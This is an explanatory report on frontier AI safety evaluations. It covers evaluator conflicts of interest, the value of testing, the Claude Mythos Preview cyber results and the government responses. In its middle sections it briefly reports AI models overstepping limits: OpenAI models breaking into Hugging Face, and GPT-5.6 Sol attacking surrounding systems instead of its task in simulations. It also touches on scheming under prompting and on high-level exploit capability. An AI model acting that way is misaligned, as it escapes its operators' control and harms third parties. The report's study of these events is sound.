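Financial auditing has a similar conflict of interest, since companies hire and pay the firms that check their accounts. Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from the energy company Enron while approving accounts that hid much of its debt. Andersen had a lot to lose by objecting, and its approval reassured investors before Enron collapsed in 2001.

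AI evaluators depend less on money from the companies they assess. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, which rules out owning equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic also gave a METR team access similar to an employee's and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators. But Anthropic still decides which evaluators get access, and one that offends it could lose that access rather than fees.

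The terms of a review matter as much as who pays for it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, discloses that Anthropic could veto its publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, a veto makes a favorable review less convincing, because outsiders can't tell how many unfavorable ones the company might have blocked. METR's November reviews had better terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

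An honest review can also miss things. METR wrote that the practices it used in its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage would not be robust against a developer trying to game them. Separating an evaluation from any product launch makes it harder to use as a seal of approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did this by assessing the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during one fixed month.

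### What evaluators say in their defense

Evaluators can reply that they never certified anything. In 2024 METR said that it had not meant to claim it had audited any model, and that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. It called its early work informal pilots or research collaborations. METR did this work under nondisclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found and no formal expectation that its findings would affect deployment. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that METR's testers could not train the model further and did not have the final version.

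METR published this clarification because people had been confused about its role, which confirms that the critics had a point. A reader who sees an outside tester named in a system card may assume that the tester approved the model. METR's role has also grown since 2024, and companies now talk openly about external auditors.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks such talk is premature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Accountants, by contrast, can at least compare a company's books with accounting rules.

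A second reply is that even if nobody tested their models, developers would still claim they were safe or release them without making any claim. When *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* appeared in March 2025, DeepSeek had released its V3 model with no safety evaluation in the model card, and Alibaba had published only a cursory one for Qwen-2, with nothing on weapons. This reply is weaker when the developer has to convince a cautious regulator or customer, because a safety claim is more persuasive when a test supports it.

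Evaluators also point out that publishing evidence lets other people object to it. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. The second accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

### An evaluator that contradicted a developer

Anthropic's next report led to an open disagreement. The public version, from August 2026, described AI's speed-up of the company's research as large but "not yet" twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts METR's finding that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97,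 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was literally accurate but understated how close Anthropic was to its threshold. It placed the company below the threshold, though the evidence could not show with any confidence which side the company was on. METR's separate estimate for October was also about two, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to support a confident claim either way.

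The episode is evidence against the idea that evaluators only give companies credibility. METR used rare access, which Anthropic controlled, to correct Anthropic in public. Others could then build on the correction. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from the public report, without having seen the unredacted one, that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

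The correction depended on access to the private report, though. Anthropic published its report on August 14, and METR published its review nearly twelve weeks later, on November 5. Until then, readers of the public version had no way to discover that the private version expressed less certainty. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so the misleading phrase does not seem to have made an unsafe decision look safe.

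### What would prove that a test legitimized a model

A proven case would need a release, purchase or rule that relied on an evaluation, a result too weak to support that decision, and good reason to think the decision would have been different without the result. None of the examples above meets all three conditions. Meta's sentence about Llama 3.1 was too vague to justify releasing the weights, but nothing indicates that Meta would otherwise have kept them private. The Task Force Lima example lacks a purchase.

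Stein-Perlman doubted that evaluation results have much effect on companies' decisions about safeguards, training or deployment. If that is right, evaluations rarely legitimize a release to the company's own managers, who would have gone ahead anyway. Any legitimizing effect would have to be on people outside management who could have stopped or delayed the release, such as regulators, large customers or a board.

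Internal records would be the best evidence that a test result changed a decision. A release memo might show that managers who wanted a delay agreed to release the model because of a test run with poor elicitation. A procurement file might show that the military accepted a capability score in place of its usual field trials. A law would be easier to check because its text is public. If a legislature exempted a model from safeguards because the model had failed a multiple-choice test, anyone could see which result the exemption relied on.

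## What evaluations tell developers and governments

Claims that evaluations are beneficial have to meet the same standard. A test did not make a release safer if the developer would have released the same model on the same day with the same safeguards whatever the result. Decision theorists call the improvement a test brings to a decision its value of information, which is zero unless at least one possible result would change what somebody does.

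### When a result is worth having

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can release a model with ordinary safeguards or strong ones. Strong safeguards cost 10 units in delay and lost sales, and prevent all serious harm. Ordinary safeguards cost nothing, but a dangerous model released with them causes 100 units of harm. Strong safeguards are therefore the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. A test gives an alarm for 90% of dangerous models and, mistakenly, for 20% of harmless ones. If *L*(*a*) is the loss from action *a* and *r* is the test result, the value of the test is

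$$V=\min_a E[L(a)]-\sum_r P(r)\,\min_a E[L(a)\mid r]$$

| Chance of danger before the test | After an alarm | After no alarm | Better choice without the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 0.3% | Ordinary safeguards | 0 |
| 5% | 19% | 0.7% | Ordinary safeguards | 2.2 |
| 20% | 53% | 3% | Strong safeguards | 4.6 |
| 60% | 87% | 16% | Strong safeguards | 0 |

If a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that a model is dangerous before testing it, even an alarm leaves that chance below 10%, so the developer keeps ordinary safeguards. If the initial estimate is 60%, the developer needs strong safeguards even without an alarm. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but its result doesn't change which safeguards the developer should use in either.

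At 5%, the benefit comes from the alarm, which makes the developer more careful. At 20%, it comes entirely from the reassuring result, which lets the developer skip an expensive precaution. Critics who say that evaluations legitimize risky models object to this same inference, that a reassuring result makes a precaution unnecessary. The inference is good if the test is as accurate as the developer thinks, but otherwise it is dangerous.

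These values also limit how much harm a test can do and still be worth having. If running the test and publishing the result did 3 units of harm, the test would still be worth having at 20% but not at 5%.

The example counts everyone's losses, but a company bears only part of the harm it causes. If the developer expected to bear 8 of the 100 units, it would never spend 10 units on strong safeguards, whatever the test showed. The public would still benefit from the test if a law, or a commitment that the company kept, required strong safeguards after an alarm.

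### How tests fall behind

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, study how well a set of tests keeps up as models become more dangerous. They put danger on a single scale. The true danger of the best model, *yₜ*, rises over time, and evaluators estimate it by the most dangerous ability their tests have found, *ŷ*. The main input is the tests' sensitivity *r*(*y*), which is high at levels of danger that evaluators test well. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level *x* is

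$$P(\hat y\le x)=\exp\Big(-\int_x^{y_t} r(u)\,du\Big)$$

The estimate stays below *x* only if the tests miss everything between *x* and the true level, *yₜ*. If the tests have constant sensitivity *k*, the estimate eventually averages 1/*k* below the true level. The chance that evaluators have noticed the true level crossing a threshold *y*\* is then 1 − exp(−*k*(*yₜ* − *y*\*)).

In the illustrations, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by 1 each period until it reaches 10. The table uses sensitivities of 2 for good tests, 0.5 for fair ones and 0.1 for poor ones.

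| Tests | Chance of never noticing the crossing | Average delay when noticed, in periods |
|---|---|---|
| Good at every level | Under 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Fair at every level | 8% | 1.6 |
| Good up to level 6, then poor | 9% | 0.5 |
| Fair up to level 6, then poor | 41% | 1.3 |
| Poor up to level 6, then good | 0.03% | 1.4 |

Fair tests that stop just past the threshold miss two in five crossings. Their average delay looks shorter than that of fair tests at every level only because it excludes the missed crossings.

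Concentrating on very hard tests gives evaluators little warning. With poor tests up to level 6 and good ones beyond it, they almost always notice eventually that danger has crossed the threshold, but when the true danger reaches level 5, their average estimate is only about 1. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing investment between tests close to the current estimate, which keep it up to date, and more severe tests, which limit how late an alarm can be.

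Competition makes both harder, because companies put their money into capabilities, and faster progress leaves less time to build tests. AISI's experience with the Zero Energy range fits this. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, and GPT-6 Astra did. AISI would have learned more about the speed of progress from a test with several levels of difficulty between what the two models could do.

The theory assumes that tests never give false alarms, which makes them look more useful than they are. Its single scale also can't represent a model that is excellent at hacking and mediocre at biology. And it measures how much evaluators know, which helps little if nobody acts on it. Bova and colleagues list this inaction among the obstacles to effective testing, noting that companies under deadline pressure may dismiss early warnings as false alarms and then look for evidence to justify the dismissal.

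### Decisions that followed a result

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections. It based this decision on evaluations in which the model did better than earlier models. The company later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The new measures included classifiers that block dangerous answers, rewards for people who find ways around them, and more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights, so that a thief would need longer to copy them. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model covered in the same system card, stayed at level 2.

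Anthropic's safety framework may have required the protections for Opus 4, although the company called its decision to apply them proactive. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them, and the framework allows a higher standard than the company is sure is necessary. But by Anthropic's own summary, the framework also requires the higher standard when the company has not determined that a model is far enough below the threshold. On that reading, an inconclusive result was enough to require the protections.

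However, the Opus 4 results did not cause Anthropic to build the protections. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to start implementing them when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, because it expected that later models might. The evaluations mainly determined when the protections took effect and for which model.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and use a computer. It treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was acting as a precaution. Its framework required safeguards before release for any model rated High, but OpenAI used its own judgment in giving that rating on inconclusive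 evidence. Here too, OpenAI had started preparing before the decision, and had described its plans for stronger biological safeguards in June.

The evidence about GPT-6 Astra in 2026 was much stronger. In expert-led tests, OpenAI found that the model could take over a computer when its browser opened a web page, and could go from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. Astra also used two previously unknown flaws while solving a benchmark that OpenAI had built to check for leaked answers. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards for a "Critical" model during development as well as before release. The company isolated its testing environments, monitored all uses of Astra as an agent, and trained it to refuse more requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

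Some of the delays that summer had causes other than the evaluation. OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training for two weeks because its models had broken into Hugging Face, and it held back some larger training runs for longer while it secured them. The decision to release the model also depended on tests of behavior. In simulations based on the break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

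### Results that left plans unchanged

When a company carries on as planned after a test, outsiders often can't tell whether a different result would have stopped it. Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Sonnet 3.7 left the model at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), but they were still useful if worse results would have moved it to ASL-3. It is harder to make that case for OpenAI's 2025 biology tests of o3, because the company never said which result would have changed its conclusion.

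Developers have also made different release decisions about models with similar results. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found the two models about equally capable. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, while OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available in ChatGPT. The capability results alone did not determine these decisions. OpenAI may have had better safeguards or a greater tolerance for risk.

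AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra also did not clearly change any release decision. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards than the tested version had, and with extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. But OpenAI published the model's system card four days after AISI finished and had already rated the previous Astra "Critical", so it would probably have tightened access anyway.

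The result may have been more useful to defenders, who can't run such a test themselves. On the day AISI published it, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre released *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that progress in AI changes the risks for all organizations. Constantin reports that the center told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately. If companies fix their networks sooner as a result, publishing the test will have had a benefit that keeping it private could not.

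### How accurate the warnings were

The laboratory trial with 153 novices is the best check on the biological warnings of 2025, because participants used the same generation of models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave all participants internet access and gave half of them the leading models as well, including the Claude Opus 4 series, without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many finished three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind that researchers use to carry genes.

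Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and novices struggled to get accurate answers from them.

The trial does not prove that the alarm was false, because so few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate would require about 250 people per group. People with AI also got further through the work. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. An analysis of all the tasks, planned after the results were in, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74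 to 2.62. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out meaningful help. The trial couldn't rule it out either, though it made very large effects on novices less likely.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in an essay for METR (2026) that the result still led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. The trial also established how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. That makes any larger effect in a later trial easier to interpret.

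The trial could not inform the release of the models it tested, which were already public, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and Righetti considers the shortage of capable staff a bigger obstacle than the money. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether companies are interpreting the faster tests correctly. This works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which is impossible once the weights are public. Righetti also thinks companies should build safeguards before a trial proves they are needed, because safeguards take months to develop. The 2025 decisions look sensible by that standard, even if the models turn out to have been of little use to novices.

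In cybersecurity, by contrast, a model solved Zero Energy much sooner than AISI had expected, and Thesis9 reports that the institute repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026. AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

GPT-6.2 Astra's unbroken run of successes implies, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the test conditions. It is less certain how far this applies to real networks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose design had passed a security review, but no security team was monitoring it, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped detection. Because of the setup error, the models also began roughly where an attacker who had already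 got inside would, though without login credentials. AISI plans to test breaking in and moving around inside separately. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

AISI calls the result a floor on what the models can do. That is right for their abilities inside the range, but they might do worse against a defended company.

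Zero Energy also makes the difference between Sol and Astra look like a jump from no success to complete success. On CyScenarioBench, another cyber test run by Irregular, average success rose from 27% to 59%. Both results show rapid progress, but someone who saw only the first might think the ability had appeared suddenly.

The forecasts overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory and underestimated how soon it would take over a hardened network. Experts therefore learned something new from the more realistic tests in both areas, which is necessary for a test to be worth running.

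### Why laws depend on measurements

Laws increasingly tie obligations to measurements, though less directly than safety frameworks do. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but regulators can also base the decision on evaluations of the model's abilities. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and to summarize those assessments when they release a model.

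Neither law sets a score that a model must stay below. Regulators would need trustworthy tests to set one, and without them they must rely on cruder measures such as computing power. *The AI Eval Political Economy*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, argues that this makes evaluations central to safety policy. It also makes them politically vulnerable, because they need public money and rules that refer to their results. Commercial customers pay for narrower testing of their own products, but not for tests of distant, catastrophic risks.

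Leicht thinks evaluators could lose that support in several ways. For example, some donors fund both evaluators and the advocacy groups that want to make evaluations compulsory, so opponents can accuse the advocates of trying to create business for evaluators. Leicht proposes that evaluators become ordinary companies that stay out of politics, while governments and civil society decide what to test. Experience with financial auditing suggests that this would replace one conflict of interest with another, at least if developers paid the evaluators.

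Evaluators also have reasons to look for alarming abilities, because these attract press coverage and make the developer look impressive. People then interpret the results to suit their existing views. If a model schemes after a tester prompts it to, people who were already worried cite the scheming as evidence of danger, while skeptics attribute it to the prompt. This makes it hard to agree on a legal threshold. Leicht would prefer headlines about how often a model misbehaves, or how much damage its help would probably cause.

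The argument most relevant to backfire is Leicht's, that evaluations can get people used to doing nothing. Leicht was writing around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, when developers published worrying results and released their models anyway. Leicht argued that evaluators should have demanded a halt if the results showed serious danger. But Leicht thought the results only showed where the technology was heading, in which case dramatic publicity would make later warnings easier to dismiss. In the earlier example, a government that has heard many alarms without seeing any harm may lower its estimate of the danger until no further alarm would change its decision.

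The Astra case partly answers this, since OpenAI had defined the threshold years earlier and tightened its safeguards when the model reached it. But the company also released a model with its highest danger rating about four weeks after announcing that the model might be dangerous. If nothing terrible happens, skeptics could cite that release whenever someone proposes delaying a model because of its test results, even if the safeguards prevented the harm. Leicht suggests attaching a plain recommendation to each set of results, ranging from no release to release without limits, and stating whether the concern is the current model or its successors. People could then at least check later whether anyone had raised a false alarm.

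## What followed the 2026 evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026, cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, affected rivals, customers and governments within three months. After testing the model, Anthropic said publicly that it had judged it too good at hacking for general release. Outside testers confirmed much of what Anthropic had claimed. OpenAI began offering vetted security teams models that would help with hacking, and President Trump signed an order on testing AI models before release.

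| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits access to selected organizations |
| April 14 | OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted security professionals |
| April 23 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| April 30 | AISI reports that GPT-5.5 did almost as well as Mythos Preview in a simulated attack |
| May 7 | OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber |
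| May 21 | Trump declines to sign an order allowing up to 90 days of government review |
| June 2 | Trump signs a voluntary version allowing up to 30 days |
| June 22 | OpenAI launches the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber |

The evaluations did not necessarily cause everything further down the table. The model would have existed without any publicity, and Anthropic's announcement could have alarmed governments even if no outsider had tested the model.

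### What Anthropic tested and announced

Anthropic gave its staff an early version on February 24 and had six weeks to test the model before announcing it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had mostly saturated their existing benchmarks, so they asked it to find unknown flaws in real software. They put each program and its source code in a container with no internet access, gave the model a short prompt to look for a vulnerability, and let it read and run the code. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. Another copy then filtered out trivial reports.

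A model can't have memorized a flaw that nobody knew about, and the software's maintainers can fix the flaw afterwards. One search found a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The thousand runs in that search cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found the bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

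Mythos Preview improved most at turning flaws into working attacks. In several hundred attempts on known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, it produced 181 working exploits, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. But the test left out important parts of the browser's defenses, and nearly all the successes used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the success rate fell from 72% to 4.4%.

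Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills, and that they emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, the skills did not come from training the model to do well on cyber evaluations. Outsiders can't check this, but the model's record scores on ordinary coding tests are consistent with it.

*Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Anthropic would give access to the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage. It wrote in the system card that it had decided against general release because of the large increase in capabilities. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later added that the model's ability to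 build complete attacks was one of the main reasons for that decision.

This is the best evidence in the episode that an evaluation changed a decision. Anthropic may also have had reasons it did not give, such as an unfinished product, but on the first day it attributed the decision to the model's abilities, and its account six weeks later was consistent with that. The evaluation could have had this effect without being published, since only Anthropic needed to know the results.

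Publication carried a risk because Anthropic disclosed that the model had found flaws in every major operating system and browser while over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Anthropic withheld the details of the unpatched flaws. In some cases it published a cryptographic hash, which can later prove that a document existed without revealing its contents. Attackers learned that searching was worthwhile and how Anthropic had searched, but not where the flaws were. The news that the method worked so well was probably more useful to them than the method itself, which was simple and which Anthropic had used before.

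### What outside testers found

Later in April, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. On AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

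Since the range had no active defenders, AISI could say that the model was able to attack small, weakly defended networks, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported this as a finding that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", though AISI had not tested it on one. A published evaluation can therefore reassure people about something it never measured, even when the evaluator states the limits clearly.

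GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. At the 95% confidence level, a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%.

The AI Security Institute then obtained a newer version of Mythos Preview. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If the models were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no other model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

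In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). According to Epoch AI, the two models had seemed so close in April because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, and because several of the benchmarks were too easy to separate the two.

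The seven months also give a rough idea of how much rivals could have learned from the announcement. On the earlier trend, the best models would have reached this level by about November 2026. The announcement could bring that date forward, but it did not reveal an ability that would otherwise have gone undiscovered for years.

### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, too soon to have trained the model in response. The initial training of a large model usually takes months, and further training and safety tests add more time. Anthropic took six weeks to get from an early internal version to an announcement. Even if OpenAI had heard rumors several weeks earlier, it would not have had time to train a model from scratch.

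The abilities of GPT-5.5 therefore show that OpenAI was already developing similar capabilities. OpenAI could still have changed the release date, the safeguards or the sales pitch after April 7, since a company can change any of those in two weeks.

It can also adapt a finished model in that time. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI launched a fine-tuned version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) reports that it also added binary reverse engineering, the analysis of compiled software without its source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison describes the model as OpenAI's apparent answer to Mythos, but notes that OpenAI had launched its access program for security professionals in February. OpenAI said it was preparing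 for its own stronger models. It is hard to tell from outside whether the release was a hurried reaction or was already in preparation.

OpenAI's sales effort looks somewhat more like a reaction to Anthropic's announcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), OpenAI was presenting the model to US officials by April 22 and starting to brief the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Anthropic was at a disadvantage with the US government because the Pentagon had labeled it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over safeguards. But Anthropic's announcement had shown governments why they might want such a model, and OpenAI was able to supply one.

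OpenAI followed with GPT-5.5-Cyber on May 7. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI says that it did not intend this first preview to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, and mainly trained it to be more permissive. In the company's examples, GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit for a published flaw for users without vetted access. For vetted users, GPT-5.5 will write the exploit, and GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run it against a live target.

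The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber came 76 days after Anthropic's announcement, so its training could have been more of a response to it. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Patch Security Flaws* (2026) describes the model as part of Daybreak, a cyber defense initiative OpenAI had announced in May. OpenAI promoted the model with a record score of 85.6% on CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known software flaws, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. Fewer refusals could explain some of the gain. Eleven days earlier, Epoch AI had written that it suspected the test was essentially saturated, so the record was more useful for advertising the model than for measuring its capabilities.

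OpenAI then introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and two new levels of access in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published on August 10. Competition with Anthropic is a plausible reason for this whole line of products, but so are paying customers and OpenAI's own progress. There is therefore a moderate case that Anthropic's announcement affected how OpenAI packaged and sold its models, but the dates don't fit the claim that it affected the abilities of GPT-5.5 itself.

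AISI's tests also helped OpenAI. The government institute found GPT-5.5 nearly as good as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, and security teams could apply to use GPT-5.5. OpenAI could not have made this comparison as convincingly itself, because Anthropic controlled access to Mythos Preview.

The same result was useful to defenders. Anthropic had estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, and anyone who planned around that forecast would have moved too slowly. In a study by Landolt and colleagues, defenders did best with a 24-week head start. In practice, defenders got little more than two weeks before a comparable model went on sale, although OpenAI's safeguards kept the model's full abilities from ordinary users.

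Chinese developers could read the same announcement and test scores. It is unclear how much this changed their plans. The release of a comparable Chinese model some months later would be weak evidence of an effect, because such a model was likely anyway given the general trend. Better evidence would be a developer moving staff or computing power to cyber work soon after April 7 and giving Mythos as the reason.

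### The charge that it was marketing

Five days after the announcement, Heidy Khlaaf, whose work with West on military AI appears above, criticized it in The Observer. Khlaaf said Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or given false-positive rates, which would show how often it reported flaws that were not real. Khlaaf also said that withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image and made it harder for experts to validate the claims. In a Guardian article the same day, Khlaaf called the announcement "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf is chief AI scientist, quotes both sets of remarks.

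Others believed the announcement. Willison (2026) supported the restriction the day it was announced, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Another expert in the Observer article thought the claims looked substantial.

The complaint about validation soon became weaker, because AISI tested the model that month and by June Epoch AI had enough public results to conclude that the improvement in writing exploits was real and large. But Khlaaf was right that Anthropic controlled who could check its claims.

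Khlaaf's complaint about existing tools has held up better. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview examined it. The model found one low-severity flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was notably better at finding problems than earlier tools. AISLE, a startup, reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because recognizing a known flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

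Anthropic had given some numbers on false positives, but not the ones Khlaaf wanted. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases, but that is not a measure of how many reports were false across all the software the model searched. In curl, four of its five findings were false, though the maintainers did not think that was many. Epoch AI suspects that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgment of severity, because people have to check every report.

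Epoch AI also found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview probably contributed, but so did the amount spent on running it, since earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with equal spending. Outside evaluations had little to do with the increase. The public announcement may not have been essential either, because many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by April 7. If publicity contributed, it did so by persuading more organizations to look for flaws.

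These tests can't show what motivated Anthropic. The announcement included a price for participants once the free usage ran out, $25 per million input tokens (small chunks of text) and $125 per million output tokens, so Anthropic was planning to sell access. As with GPT-2, the warning could still have been sincere. Outside testing made it hard to argue that the warning was pure exaggeration, which also made the announcement a better advertisement, because a bank that doubted Anthropic's word in early April could rely on the British government's a few weeks later.

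### What governments did

The US government knew about the model's hacking abilities before the public announcement on April 7, because Anthropic had been discussing them with officials. Axios reported on April 22 that the National Security Agency was testing the model. Late that month, the White House reportedly urged Anthropic not to give more organizations access, on national security grounds.

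In early May, CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) notes that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, so Mythos Preview did not start this kind of testing. It may have hastened the new agreements, but the main evidence for that is their timing, and the three sets of negotiations could easily have begun before April.

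There is more direct evidence that not everything began on April 7. The White House was also discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI models for use by federal, state and local governments. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reports that two sources described the framework as fairly far along, and that one said it had been in the works before Mythos. This timing rests on a single anonymous account, but if it is right, a reader who saw only the public events would wrongly conclude that work on the framework began after Mythos.

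The link is much stronger for the executive order. On his first day in office in 2025, Trump had revoked a Biden-era requirement that companies share their safety tests. On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require AI models to be proven safe before release, like drugs. He explained that "Mythos is the first" of the models that could create vulnerabilities. CIO Dive likewise attributes the administration's change of mind to the model's debut.

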